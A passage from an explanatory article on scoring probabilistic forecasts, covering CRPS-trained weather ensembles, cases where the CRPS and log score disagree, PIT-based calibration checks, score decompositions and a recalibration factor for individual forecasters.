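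Lang and colleagues at ECMWF instead trained a network, AIFS-CRPS, on the almost fair CRPS. It receives the current weather and a set of random numbers, so each run produces a different forecast. In training, it makes two or four forecasts from the same starting point, and the score compares them with the weather six hours later. Too little or too much spread among the forecasts worsens the score, so the network has to learn how much they should differ.

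The comparison covered February to September 2024, with 50 members in each ensemble and the same starting conditions. For most variables above the surface, AIFS-CRPS improved on the physics-based ensemble by 5% to 20%. It was worse in the stratosphere, which the training gave little weight. The higher-resolution version forecast rain better for about the first eight days and worse towards the end of the 15-day range. ECMWF's user guide, *Machine Learning Process for AIFS ENS*, confirms that individual members avoid the blurring of the single-forecast model.

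ECMWF put the model into operation as AIFS ENS on 1 July 2025, alongside the physics-based system. ECMWF (2025) reported gains of up to 20% on measures such as surface temperature. In the second version, introduced on 12 May 2026, ECMWF replaced the almost fair CRPS with a "multi-scale" loss.

### Google's models and the question of location

The main alternative to CRPS training is diffusion, the method behind many image generators, in which a network turns random noise into a forecast over many passes. Google DeepMind's diffusion model GenCast was the first machine-learning system to clearly beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, with a better CRPS on 97% of 1,320 combinations of variable and forecast range. A CRPS-trained network needs only one pass per forecast step. ECMWF's *AIFS ENS becomes operational* also reports that the centre's own CRPS-trained model was more accurate than diffusion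 models in tests.

Google DeepMind reached the same result with a model called FGN, which Alet, Price and colleagues (2025) describe in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*. They trained it on the fair CRPS with two members per example. On weather from 2023, FGN had a better CRPS than GenCast on 99.9% of the targets, by 6.5% on average, and produced a forecast eight times faster. FGN was trained on the score used in the comparison and GenCast was not, which might explain part of the gap. But FGN was also better at predicting the tracks of tropical cyclones, which was not part of its training objective. Its average track three days ahead was about as accurate as GenCast's two days ahead. Some of this improvement came from FGN's shorter time steps, but a version with GenCast's 12-hour steps was still more accurate than GenCast from two days ahead onwards.

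The training score is computed separately at each location, so it doesn't measure whether a forecast gets the relationships between locations right. Suppose a storm will hit either both of two neighbouring towns or neither, with equal chances. A model that simulates each town independently, with a 50% chance of a storm in each, gets the best possible expected CRPS. But half of its simulated futures show a storm in only one town, which would mislead anyone estimating the total damage. FGN's design discourages this error. A single list of 32 random numbers drives all the differences between members, across 87 million output values, so the network cannot easily vary one town without varying its neighbour. To check, Alet and colleagues averaged the forecasts over areas from 120 to 3,828 km across and computed the CRPS of those averages. FGN beat GenCast by 8.7%, a larger margin than on single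 locations. However, the design doesn't guarantee realistic spatial patterns, and some humidity maps showed faint honeycomb patterns.

Google's newest model, WeatherNext 3, also trains on the CRPS. *WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that issues 64 forecasts every hour, up to 15 days ahead, and takes satellite images directly as input. The paper reports substantially lower errors for surface temperature than competing global models, including at weather stations that were not in the training data. Search, Gemini and Maps now use the model, according to Google's *Introducing WeatherNext 3, our most advanced and accurate global weather AI model* (2026).

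Rasp and colleagues also had to correct a side effect of training on the score. The network learns to match its spread to its errors on the past weather used in training. Its errors on new weather are larger, so the ensemble comes out too narrow. To correct this, they switch off random parts of the network. During training, both members of a pair have the same parts switched off, so the spread the network learns does not include the variation this causes. In real forecasts, each member has different parts switched off, which widens the ensemble.

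Training at this scale takes a lot of computing, but results from a smaller model suggest that much of the gain does not depend on it. *Sonny-ENS* (Cheon, 2026) combined three small networks, trained on the fair CRPS in 2.7 days on a single graphics processor. On weather from 2022, its 51 forecasts had a better CRPS than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on 96% of 570 targets, and their average CRPS over the first ten days was 8.3% lower. They also beat the operational version of GenCast on 69% of targets. FGN still did better, with an average CRPS 6.3% lower than that of Sonny-ENS.

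The comparison with ECMWF gives Sonny-ENS an advantage at short range because Sonny-ENS started from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that also supplied the correct answers, while ECMWF's ensemble started from the data available at the time. When Cheon started Sonny-ENS from operational data instead, its CRPS one day ahead worsened by 9% to 14%, roughly the size of its average lead over ECMWF. After day 10, the change was under 1.5%.

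## Where the two scores disagree

For the Danish deaths, the logarithmic score and the CRPS both ranked B ahead of A, but they don't always agree. On average, every strictly proper score ranks the true distribution best. Real forecasts are never exactly true, though, and two such scores can rank a pair of them in opposite orders. Patton's *Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts* (2020) shows that this disagreement can persist no matter how many outcomes we score.

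Forecasts A and B are an example. Suppose the same kind of question comes up repeatedly and the outcomes follow N(15, 7), which is wider than A and narrower than B.

| Forecast | Average log score | Average CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| N(15, 7), the truth | 3.36 | 3.95 |
| A, N(15, 5) | 3.51 | 4.04 |
| B, N(15, 10) | 3.47 | 4.10 |

B has the better log score, and A has the better CRPS. The log score penalizes A heavily when an outcome lands far from the center of its forecast, because the penalty grows with the square of the distance. The CRPS grows only in proportion to the distance, so it penalizes A's narrowness less.

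The two scores disagree about A and B only if the true standard deviation is between 6.8 and 7.3. Below that range both favour A, and above it both favour B. Du gives an example of a larger disagreement, in which the outcomes follow N(0, 1) and the forecasts have standard deviations of σ and 1/σ. With σ = 2, the log score favours the wide forecast (an average of 1.74 against 2.23), while the CRPS favours the narrow one (0.61 against 0.66). The spherical score, another strictly proper rule, gives both forecasts the same average score. Du warns that the example doesn't mean the log score favours wide forecasts in general.

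### When all proper scores agree

Patton proves that every proper score ranks two forecasters the same way, given enough data, if three conditions hold:

- one forecaster knows everything the other knows, and something more
- both use correct models
- neither has to estimate the model's parameters from limited data.

*Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) simulates five forecasters who predict how long something will take to fail. Three have increasing amounts of information and use it correctly. The other two have the full information but misuse it, one too pessimistically and one too optimistically. The CRPS and the log score both rank the first three correctly, from most to least informed, and put the best-informed of them ahead of the other two. The linear score, which is improper, puts the pessimist first.

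Outside such simulations, at least one condition nearly always fails. Patton simulates 10,000 days of stock returns with changing volatility and a long tail of losses. One forecaster fits a normal curve to the previous 100 days, which is the wrong shape but requires estimating only one number. The other uses the previous 100 returns as an ensemble, which can take any shape but is noisier. The normal curve scores better on a CRPS that weights both tails equally, and the ensemble scores better when the weights favour the side of large losses. Both versions of the CRPS are proper, so two proper scores can rank the same forecasters differently even when they differ only in their weights.

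Patton also finds that rankings reverse in real point forecasts of American inflation from 1982 to 2016. Professional forecasters were slightly more accurate than a survey of households under squared error, but less accurate under some other rules that also reward reporting the mean. None of these differences was statistically significant.

Averaging over questions of different sizes can also make the two scores rank forecasters differently. In the earlier example of two countries, the forecaster with the larger relative error had the better average CRPS. That forecaster has the worse average log score, because the errors add 0.46 to it and only 0.16 to the other forecaster's, whatever the size of the country.

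Propriety doesn't resolve any of these cases, because it only identifies the best possible forecast. *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* (2024) notes that, in general, strict propriety doesn't guarantee how forecasts close to the best one are ranked.

### A forecast with two peaks

Suppose a court ruling will move a share price up or down by about 5, and the forecaster has no idea which. The forecaster puts half the probability on a normal curve centred on −5 and half on one centred on 5, each with a standard deviation of 1.

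| Outcome | Density | Log score | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, between the peaks | 0.0000015 | 13.4 | 2.2 |
| 5, at a peak | 0.20 | 1.6 | 2.6 |

An outcome of 0 was nearly impossible under this forecast, yet it gets a lower (better) CRPS than an outcome at a peak. At any threshold well between the peaks, the forecast CDF is 50%, so the Brier score there is 0.25 whichever side the outcome falls on. If the outcome is 5, the Brier score is higher than 0.25 at thresholds just below 5, because the CDF has already risen towards 75% there.

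For any forecast, moving the outcome y upwards changes the CRPS at a rate of 2F(y) − 1, which is negative below the median and positive above it. A forecast therefore gets its best CRPS when the outcome is at its median, and the median of this forecast lies in the gap.

Du regards this as a serious defect. A developer who submitted such a forecast would have to hope for an outcome to which the forecast gave almost no probability. Du concludes that evaluations of probabilistic forecasts should always include the log score.

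The usual reply is that scores are meant to compare forecasts of the same outcome, whereas the table compares two outcomes for the same forecast. Du acknowledges in a footnote that varying the forecast is more usual. Waghmare and Ziegel support the reply formally by showing that adding any function of the outcome to a score makes no difference to its use. For example, a scorer could add 1 to every forecaster's CRPS whenever the outcome falls between −1 and 1. The outcome of 0 would then score 3.2, worse than the other outcome's 2.6, but no comparison between forecasters would change.

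The CRPS also remains proper for beliefs with two peaks, so a forecaster has no reason to hide either peak. Someone who holds this two-peaked belief expects an average CRPS of 2.78 from reporting it, compared with 3.05 from a single broad normal curve with the same mean and standard deviation, and 4.44 from N(0, 1), which peaks between the belief's two peaks.

Du also compares two forecasts on one outcome, which is a harder case. Suppose the whole forecast is shifted up by 5, so that its peaks are at 0 and 10, and the outcome is 0.

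| Forecast | Log score at 0 | CRPS at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Peaks at −5 and 5 | 13.4 | 2.2 |
| Peaks at 0 and 10 | 1.6 | 2.6 |

The shifted forecast's density at the outcome is about 134,000 times as high, but its CRPS is still worse. Du calls a score "implausible" if this can happen however large the ratio of densities is, and shows that the CRPS has this property. The disagreement can also affect how a model is fitted. If every outcome were close to 0 and a modeller could only slide the two-peaked shape left or right, minimising the CRPS would centre the gap between the peaks on the outcomes, while minimising the log score would put a peak there.

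Propriety does not determine how to rank two badly wrong forecasts, so a defence of the CRPS has to rest on how people use forecasts. The CRPS is twice the average pinball loss, so it averages the losses of readers who act on different quantiles. Readers who act on a low quantile do better with the shifted forecast, whose low quantiles are near 0. Readers who act on a high quantile do better with the original, because they plan for about 5 instead of about 10. If the peaks were infinitely thin, the two groups' losses would balance exactly and both forecasts would score 2.5. The CRPS values are close because the two forecasts serve these readers about equally well on average. Someone who wants to know which forecaster understood the situation would probably choose the shifted forecast without hesitation.

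Du also objects that converting forecasts of wind speed into forecasts of wind power can reverse the CRPS's ranking of them, though never the log score's. In Du's example, the CRPS reverses its ranking of two forecasts if the speed turns out to be between 11.5 and 11.9. This is a problem if the score is supposed to measure knowledge of the wind, but it matters less to an electricity company, which loses money on errors in power and can score the power forecast directly.

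### Credit for being close

The opposite view is that probability placed near the outcome deserves credit. *A Market for Trading Forecasts* (Raja, Pinson and colleagues, 2022) formally defines this property, called sensitivity to distance. One forecast is more distant from the outcome than another if it puts at least as much probability below every value less than the outcome, and at least as much above every value greater than the outcome. A score is sensitive to distance if the more distant forecast always scores worse. The CRPS has this property and the log score does not.

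The definition of sensitivity to distance covers fewer cases than its name suggests. Under it, neither of the two-peaked forecasts above is more distant from 0 than the other, so it doesn't determine which should score better. Du notes that Staël von Holstein, who showed that the ranked probability score has this property, admitted that the definition was restrictive.

Football forecasters have argued over the ranked probability score, the forerunner of the CRPS for ordered categories. A draw lies between a home win and an away win, and in 2012 Constantinou and Fenton argued that a scorer should take this order into account. They invented five matches, each with two forecasts and a result, and chose the forecast that they thought deserved to win. Only the ranked probability score agreed with them on all five. In the most contentious match, the home team wins:

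| Home, draw, away | Log score | Brier score | Ranked probability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57%, 33%, 10% | 0.562 | 0.304 | 0.195 |
| 60%, 20%, 20% | 0.511 | 0.240 | 0.200 |

Constantinou and Fenton preferred the top forecast, although it gave the actual result less probability. They argued that it pointed more clearly to a home win and would have been more useful to a gambler betting against an away win, because it gave that bet a 90% chance of winning instead of 80%.

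Wheatcroft (2019), in *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches*, replies that one result cannot show which forecast was better, because that depends on the match's true probabilities. Even if a home win had been certain, the ranked probability score would favour the forecast that gave it less probability, because that forecast put more on a draw, which could not happen. Moving three percentage points in that forecast from the draw to the away win would make the score favour the other one. For the gambler, Wheatcroft suggests scoring the yes/no forecast of an away win separately, since a forecaster could be good at that and poor at telling home wins from draws.

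Wheatcroft then tests how quickly each score identifies a forecaster who knows the true probabilities. In one test, the probabilities of a home win, draw and away win in each match are either 60%, 25% and 15% or 60%, 15% and 25%, at random. One forecaster always knows which set applies, and the other always forecasts the wrong set. The average gap between their scores reaches two standard errors after about 156 matches under the log score and 252 under the ranked probability score. Both forecasters give a home win 60%, so they get the same log score when the home team wins. The ranked probability score adds noise in those matches because it favours whichever forecaster gave the away win less probability.

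A larger simulation used bookmakers' odds from 39,343 real matches. The log score again picked out the perfect forecaster most reliably, and the ranked probability score came last when the two forecasters were nearly equal. However, one forecaster in these tests is always perfect, and Wheatcroft leaves comparing two imperfect ones to future work. The results are good evidence that the log score uses data efficiently, but they don't show that a score should give no credit for putting probability close to the actual outcome when every forecaster is imperfect.

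### Influenza models

*Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* argues for giving credit to probability placed near the outcome, using two invented forecasts of how many hospital beds will be needed. The forecasts, F and G, are negative binomial distributions, which are lopsided curves for counts, and the outcome is 190 beds. The example uses the weighted interval score in place of the CRPS.

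| | Forecast F | Forecast G |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 60 | 80 |
| Standard deviation | 31 | 27 |
| 95% quantile | 118 | 128 |
| Log score at 190 | 9.37 | 9.69 |
| Weighted interval score at 190 | 105.3 | 88.9 |

The interval scores are from the *Correction* by Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2022), which replaced slightly lower values in the original paper. F has the better log score because its wider spread makes 190 about 1.4 times as probable as under G, though both probabilities are below 1 in 10,000. G has the better interval score because its quantiles are closer to 190. A hospital that prepared for the 95% quantile would have been 62 beds short with G and 72 short with F. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* cites the statistician Robert Winkler's view that local scores suit scientific inference and distance-sensitive scores suit many decisions.

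The same paper compares the scores on real forecasts from 26 models in the CDC's 2016/17 influenza contest. The weighted interval score and the CRPS agreed almost perfectly, but both agreed only moderately with the log score, partly because of two versions of a model called FluOutlook. Their forecasts had fairly accurate centres but much too thin tails, so they did well on the CRPS and exceptionally badly on the log score. All the scores still ranked the same three models best.

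### Questions about AI on Metaculus

Metaculus compared two ways of combining its users' forecasts on 88 resolved numerical questions about artificial intelligence. The Community Prediction is a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. The Metaculus Prediction gives more weight to users with good records and then "extremises" the result, making it more confident to correct for a supposed human bias towards caution. With every question's range rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the average CRPS was 0.096 for the Community Prediction, 0.103 for the Metaculus Prediction and 0.172 for a flat forecast.

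The simpler method was also ahead on the log score, by a clearer margin. A co-author of the post explained in the comments that the crowd was already overconfident on the questions where it did worst, and extremising increased that overconfidence. Extra overconfidence hardly changes a CRPS that is already bad, but it can make a log score much worse. For example, halving Forecast A's standard deviation to 2.5 would have raised its CRPS for the Danish deaths only from 9.0 to 10.4, but its log score from 5.3 to 13.0.

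### Choosing a score

If the scorer knows what the forecast is for, the user's losses should settle the disagreement between the scores. Suppose again that forecasts A and B describe a hospital network's demand for a drug, in thousands of doses, and that the true distribution is N(15, 7). Each leftover dose wastes $1.

| Cost of a missing dose | Average cost, ordering from A | Average cost, ordering from B |
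|---|---|---|
| $4 | $10,100 | $10,400 |
| $99 | $25,700 | $23,300 |

The network with moderate shortage costs should prefer A, which has the better CRPS, and the one with extreme shortage costs should prefer B, which has the better log score. Neither network needs a general-purpose score, because the pinball loss at the quantile it orders measures its cost.

Many people who score forecasts don't know who will use them. *ScoringBench* serves no single application, so it reports a set of proper scores. Patton instead advises people who run surveys and contests to announce one specific score in advance, so that forecasters can fit their imperfect models to it. With little data, though, a method that gives more stable estimates may do better than fitting to that score. Patton also warns that averaging across several scores can hide a forecaster who is best on the one that matters.

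The format often removes the choice, since forecasts given as quantiles or samples usually get the CRPS or an approximation to it.

Choosing between the log score and the CRPS means deciding how much one disastrous forecast should count. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* suggests that the log score may be more appropriate if a single misguided forecast would have severe consequences, and that the CRPS can seem lenient in such settings. That leniency is useful for fitting models that are known to be wrong. *Bayesian Stacking via Proper Scoring Rule Optimization using a Gibbs Posterior* (2025) notes that, for such models, fitting by the CRPS is often more robust than fitting by the log score and can give sharper and better calibrated forecasts.

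The evidence is mixed on which score is noisier. Wheatcroft's simulations favour the log score, while the Metaculus author thought that local scores, such as the log score, "likely add noise" in practice. The choice makes little difference for A and B. If B is the true distribution, the gap between their scores reaches two standard errors after about 28 questions under the log score and 32 under the CRPS. If A is true, it takes about 11 questions under either score.

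These counts assume that one of the forecasts is exactly right. When both forecasts have tails that are too thin, a few surprising outcomes can dominate the average log score, and a ranking based on 88 questions may depend on two or three of them. A scorer can check for this by leaving out each forecaster's worst few questions and seeing whether the ranking changes.

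## Calibration and sharpness

An average score does not tell a forecaster what to fix, because distributions that are too narrow, centred in the wrong place or merely vague can all score equally badly. Calibration and sharpness help to separate these faults. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so it depends on both the forecasts and the outcomes. Sharpness is how concentrated a forecast is, whatever the outcome. Forecast A, N(15, 5), was sharper than forecast B, N(15, 10), before the number of Danish deaths was known. Sharpness alone is not evidence that a forecast is right, since, as *An Interval-Score ROC Curve for Assessment, Calibration and Ensembling of Probabilistic Forecasts* (2026) points out, normal forecasts with the same width and different centres are equally sharp.

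### The probability integral transform

For yes/no forecasts, calibration means that events given an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time. A forecaster of quantities may never issue the same distribution twice, so there are no obvious groups in which to count outcomes. The usual solution is to record the value of each forecast's CDF at the outcome, called the probability integral transform (PIT). It is the probability the forecast gave to values at or below the outcome. For the Danish deaths, the PIT is 0.009 under A and 0.119 under B. For Refsgaard's forecast of Biden's vote share, N(54, 3), it is 0.25.

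If the forecasts are calibrated, the outcome lands below the 10% quantile 10% of the time, below the 20% quantile 20% of the time, and so on. The PIT is below 0.1 exactly when the outcome is below the 10% quantile. The PIT values therefore spread evenly between 0 and 1, and their histogram is flat, whatever the shapes of the distributions. The table gives the percentage of PIT values in each fifth of the range when a forecaster repeatedly makes the same mistake.

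| Forecast | True distribution | 0–0.2 | 0.2–0.4 | 0.4–0.6 | 0.6–0.8 | 0.8–1 | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N(15, 5) | N(15, 5) | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | flat |
| N(15, 5) | N(15, 10) | 34 | 11 | 10 | 11 | 34 | U |
| N(15, 10) | N(15, 5) | 5 | 26 | 39 | 26 | 5 | hump |
| N(15, 5) | N(10, 5) | 56 | 21 | 12 | 7 | 3 | slope |

If a forecaster's distributions are too narrow, too many outcomes fall in the tails and the histogram is U-shaped. If they are too wide, it has a hump in the middle. If the centres are too high, most outcomes fall in the lower part of the forecasts and the histogram slopes down to the right. If they are too low, it slopes up. It takes a fair amount of data to see these shapes. With 100 forecasts and ten bars, each bar should contain about ten values, but chance alone typically changes that count by about three.

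Weather forecasters make the same check on an ensemble by noting the outcome's rank among the members. The outcome of 3.2 is lower than all ten draws from A in the first section, so it has the lowest of the 11 possible ranks. Rainfall needs an adjustment because its CDF jumps at zero. If the forecast gave a dry day a 30% chance and the day is dry, the scorer records a random number between 0 and 0.3.

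The share of PIT values between 0.05 and 0.95 equals the share of outcomes inside the forecasts' central 90% intervals. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) shows that checking central intervals at every level amounts to folding the PIT values around 0.5 and testing whether the folded values are uniformly distributed. Folding discards whether each outcome fell above or below the forecast median, so forecasts that are centred too high are harder to recognise.

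### Forecasters who pass the test

A flat histogram does not prove that the forecasts are good. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, demonstrate this with a simulation of 10,000 rounds. Each round first draws μ, which might represent the current state of the atmosphere, from N(0, 1), and then draws the outcome from N(μ, 1).

- The ideal forecaster sees μ and reports N(μ, 1).
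- The climatological forecaster ignores μ and always reports N(0, 1.41), the long-run distribution of the outcomes.
- Hamill's forecaster, named after the meteorologist Thomas Hamill, hands each forecast to one of three students at random. One student's centre is 0.5 too high, another's is 0.5 too low, and the third has the right centre but a standard deviation of 1.3 instead of 1.

All three histograms came out essentially flat.

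| Forecaster | Outcomes inside the 90% interval | Average width of that interval | Log score | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 90.0% | 3.29 | 1.41 | 0.56 |
| Climatological | 90.7% | 4.65 | 1.75 | 0.78 |
| Hamill's | 89.5% | 3.62 | 1.52 | 0.61 |

The climatological forecaster passes the calibration test because its distribution matches the long-run frequency of outcomes, although it is little help on any given day. Hamill's forecaster passes because the students' errors cancel. Outcomes fall below the 10% quantile 21.7% of the time for the student who aims too high, 3.7% for the one who aims too low and 4.8% for the one whose forecasts are too wide, an average of 10.1%.

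Without the third student, 12.7% of the values would lie in each outermost tenth. The histogram would be a shallow U, suggesting that the distributions are too narrow, even though both remaining students report the right width. In *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts* (2001), Hamill warns that flat and U-shaped histograms can both mislead.

Gneiting and colleagues conclude that a flat histogram is necessary but not sufficient for a forecaster to be ideal. They add a check that compares the average of all the forecast distributions with the distribution of all the outcomes. Hamill's forecaster fails this check because the average of the students' forecast distributions has a standard deviation of 1.55, compared with 1.41 for the outcomes. The climatological forecaster also passes, so something other than calibration has to distinguish it from the ideal forecaster.

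### Sharpness subject to calibration

Gneiting and colleagues propose maximising the sharpness of the forecasts subject to calibration. Among calibrated forecasters, the best is the one with the most concentrated distributions. In the simulation, this is the ideal forecaster, whose 90% intervals are 29% narrower than the climatological forecaster's.

They also apply the principle to 5,136 forecasts of wind speed, made two hours ahead for a wind farm on the border of Oregon and Washington in 2003. The widths and scores are in metres per second.

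| Method | Histogram | Average width, 50% interval | Average width, 90% interval | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest speed plus the 19 most recent errors | flat | 2.63 | 7.51 | 1.20 |
| Standard time-series model | hump | 2.74 | 6.55 | 1.12 |
| Model using weather regimes and nearby towers | flat | 2.20 | 5.31 | 0.97 |

The third model is both calibrated and the sharpest. The simplest method also has a flat histogram, but it has the worst score, behind a model that fails the test. Compared with that model, the simplest method has narrower 50% intervals but wider 90% intervals, so which of the two is sharper depends on the measure. Entropy is a common alternative to interval width, but *A Measure of Predictive Sharpness for Probabilistic Models* (2025) notes that it can be nearly the same for distributions that concentrate their probability quite differently.

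In *Evaluating Density Forecasts*, the economists James Mitchell and Kenneth Wallis object that the simulation has features that are unrealistic for time series. They call it an insecure foundation for the claim that existing calibration checks are inadequate in practice. Economists commonly check that successive PIT values are unrelated as well as evenly spread. The simulated rounds are independent of each other, so this extra check cannot reveal a fault in any of the forecasters. In a real series, good and bad conditions tend to persist, and a forecaster who ignores this will make errors in streaks. The wind data partly support the objection. The simplest method passed the histogram test, but its PIT values two hours apart were correlated, which should not happen with correct two-hour forecasts.

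The principle also needs a stricter notion of calibration than a flat histogram. Gneiting and colleagues construct forecasts that pass the histogram test and are sharper than the ideal forecaster's. Suppose wild and calm days are equally common, and outcomes have a standard deviation of 1 on wild days and 0.25 on calm days. Their method can give forecasts with a standard deviation of 0.79 on wild days, which is too narrow, and 0.40 on calm days, which is too wide. The two errors cancel exactly in the histogram.

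The strictest notion, auto-calibration, rules this out. It requires that whenever the forecaster issues a particular distribution, the outcomes follow that distribution. The outcome then behaves like another draw from the forecast, so the average distance between a draw and the outcome equals the average distance between two draws. The expected CRPS is therefore half the average distance between two draws. This measures only spread, so among auto-calibrated forecasters the sharpest has the best expected score.

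### Splitting a score into three parts

A proper score rewards calibration and sharpness together, and the average score can be taken apart again afterwards. Allan Murphy worked out how to do this for the Brier score in 1973. Arnold, Walz and colleagues (2023), in *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score*, do the same for the CRPS, using the form

average score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty.

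Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance to 50 events, of which 35 happen, and a 20% chance to another 50, of which 15 happen. The average Brier score is 0.22. Recalibrating the forecasts to the observed frequencies, 70% and 30%, lowers the average score to 0.21.

- Uncertainty is the score from always forecasting the overall frequency, here 50%. It is 0.25 and depends only on the outcomes.
- Miscalibration is the improvement from recalibrating, 0.22 − 0.21 = 0.01. It is zero if the stated probabilities were right.
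- Discrimination is the recalibrated forecasts' advantage over the overall frequency, 0.25 − 0.21 = 0.04. It is zero if the forecaster cannot tell one case from another.

The sum 0.01 − 0.04 + 0.25 gives back 0.22.

The recalibrated forecast of a quantity is a whole distribution. Suppose deaths follow N(10, 5) in mild epidemics and N(20, 5) in severe ones, and the two kinds are equally common. The table gives the expected CRPS of four forecasters.

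| Forecaster | CRPS | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the kind of epidemic, reports the right width | 2.82 | 0 | 1.22 | 4.04 |
| Knows the kind, reports half the right width | 3.05 | 0.23 | 1.22 | 4.04 |
| Always reports the long-run mixture of both kinds | 4.04 | 0 | 0 | 4.04 |
| Always reports forecast A | 4.18 | 0.14 | 0 | 4.04 |

The overconfident forecaster in the second row scores better than the perfectly calibrated one in the third. The second forecaster can improve its score by 0.23 just by widening its distributions, but the last two cannot get below 4.04 without learning to tell the epidemics apart. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) states more generally that recalibrating after the fact reduces only the miscalibration term.

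Waghmare and Ziegel give the same formula for any proper score. Miscalibration is the average divergence between the forecast and its recalibrated version, discrimination is the average divergence between the long-run distribution and the recalibrated forecast, and uncertainty is the entropy of the long-run distribution.

The miscalibration term can detect errors that the PIT histogram misses. In an example that Arnold and colleagues analyse, a forecaster predicts a uniform distribution on [−1, 0] half the time and on [0, 1] otherwise, but the outcomes are concentrated towards −1 and 1. The PIT histogram slopes down for the negative forecasts and up for the positive ones, so the combined histogram is flat. But the CRPS splits into 1/30 − 4/15 + 2/5 = 1/6, where the first term, 1/30, is the miscalibration.

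The formula is harder to apply to real data, because when no two forecasts are identical, each recalibrated distribution rests on a single outcome and puts all its probability there. The recalibrated forecasts then score a perfect zero, so the original forecasts' entire score counts as miscalibration. Arnold and colleagues avoid this by requiring that a forecast of higher values never gets a recalibrated version with lower ones. For the European weather centre's one-day-ahead ensemble forecasts of daily rain at Frankfurt airport, they find a CRPS of 0.75 mm, which is 0.34 for miscalibration, minus 0.80 for discrimination, plus 1.21 for uncertainty. The ensemble was good at telling wet days from dry ones but poorly calibrated.

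The 0.34 figure depends on the method, since three other methods put the miscalibration between 0.08 and 0.18. The recalibration is also scored on the same outcomes it was fitted to. *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts* (2026) cautions that such a fit can look too good in small samples. A forecaster should therefore not expect to recover the whole miscalibration term on new questions.

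### A recalibration factor for individuals

Most people who keep a list of forecasts have too few to use these methods. In *Use Normal Predictions*, Refsgaard suggests that they instead calculate the root mean square of their standardised errors. A standardised error is the distance from the centre of the forecast to the outcome, divided by the stated standard deviation. A calibrated forecaster gets about 1. A larger number means that the distributions were too narrow, and a smaller one means that they were too wide.

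The standardised errors are −2.36 for Danish deaths and −0.67 for Biden's vote share. Their squares are 5.57 and 0.44, their mean is 3.01, and its square root is 1.73. Refsgaard therefore concludes that future intervals should be 73% wider. Multiplying the standard deviations of the past normal forecasts by 1.73 would also have given them the best total log score of any multiplier.

A commenter asked why the target is 1 and not 0, as it is for ordinary errors. Refsgaard answered that the factor measures only calibration. Someone could reach 0.17 by making both forecasts ten times as wide, and the method would then advise shrinking them to the same widths it advised before, about 8.7 thousand deaths for the Danish forecast. People who know very little can also reach the target of 1, as the climatological forecaster shows.

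A perfectly calibrated forecaster would get a factor of 1.73 or more about 5% of the time, so the result is reason to suspect overconfidence. But two forecasts are too few to estimate the right factor precisely. Its 90% confidence interval runs from 1.0 to 7.7, whereas with twenty forecasts and the same result it would run from 1.4 to 2.4. The Danish forecast alone gives 2.36, and the election alone gives 0.67, which would mean narrowing future intervals by a third. Refsgaard acknowledges the uncertainty in the post.

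Using the factor also means assuming that all the forecasts are wrong in the same way, but errors about a new epidemic may have little in common with errors about an election with plenty of polls. Applying 1.73 to the election forecast widens it from 3 points to 5.2 and cuts Biden's chance of winning the popular vote from 91% to 78%, mostly because of the error in the epidemic forecast.

A third problem is that the method treats every error as one of width. Suppose a forecaster states the right width but always places the centre one standard deviation too high. The factor averages about 1.41, so the forecaster widens every distribution by 41%. This reduces the expected log score penalty only from 0.50 to 0.35, whereas lowering the centres would remove it. Both of Refsgaard's forecasts were too high, and their standardised errors average −1.5. That average accounts for three quarters of the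 mean square, so misplaced centres explain the data at least as well as narrow widths. Part of Refsgaard's own lesson from the election was that 53% would have been a better guess than 54%, which is a correction to the centre. Recording the average of the standardised errors as well as their root mean square takes no extra work and distinguishes the two faults once there are enough forecasts.

The method also relies on the normal curve. Squaring gives extreme errors great influence, so if they are more common than under a normal curve, one of them can determine the factor for years. For forecasts of other shapes, Refsgaard suggests computing the PIT and converting it to the standardised error that has the same probability below it on a normal curve. For example, a logistic forecast with A's centre and standard deviation has a PIT of 0.014 for the Danish outcome, which converts to −2.21 instead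 of −2.36. This corrects for the shape of the forecast, but a single extreme error can still have great influence on the factor.

Alternatively, one can look at the PIT values themselves. They work for any continuous distribution, no single value can dominate, and they distinguish a wrong centre from a wrong width. They are modestly less efficient when the errors are normal. If a forecaster's distributions should be 1.5 times as wide, detecting this at two standard errors takes about 18 forecasts using the width factor and about 26 using the excess of PIT values below 0.1 or above 0.9.

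Someone with twenty forecasts can do the check by hand. If the forecasts are calibrated, about two values should be below 0.1 and about two above 0.9. Five at each end would suggest that the distributions are too narrow, while five below 0.1 and none above 0.9 would suggest that their centres are too high. Twenty values are far too few to judge calibration in the far tails.

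## Prediction intervals around a point estimate

Many forecasters report a range around their best guess instead of a whole distribution. For example, one could summarize forecast A as 15 thousand deaths, with an 80% chance of between 8.6 and 21.4 thousand. Statisticians call such a range a prediction interval. Many people call it a confidence interval, a name they use for three different things.

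### Three intervals with one name

Suppose a hospital network has recorded demand for a drug over nine winters, and the average was 15,000 doses. Winter demand is normally distributed, with a known standard deviation of 5,000 doses.

| Type of interval | What it should contain | 80% interval, in thousands |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence interval | the long-run average demand | 12.9 to 17.1 |
| Credible interval | the long-run average demand | 13.5 to 17.5 |
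| Prediction interval | next winter's demand | 8.2 to 21.8 |

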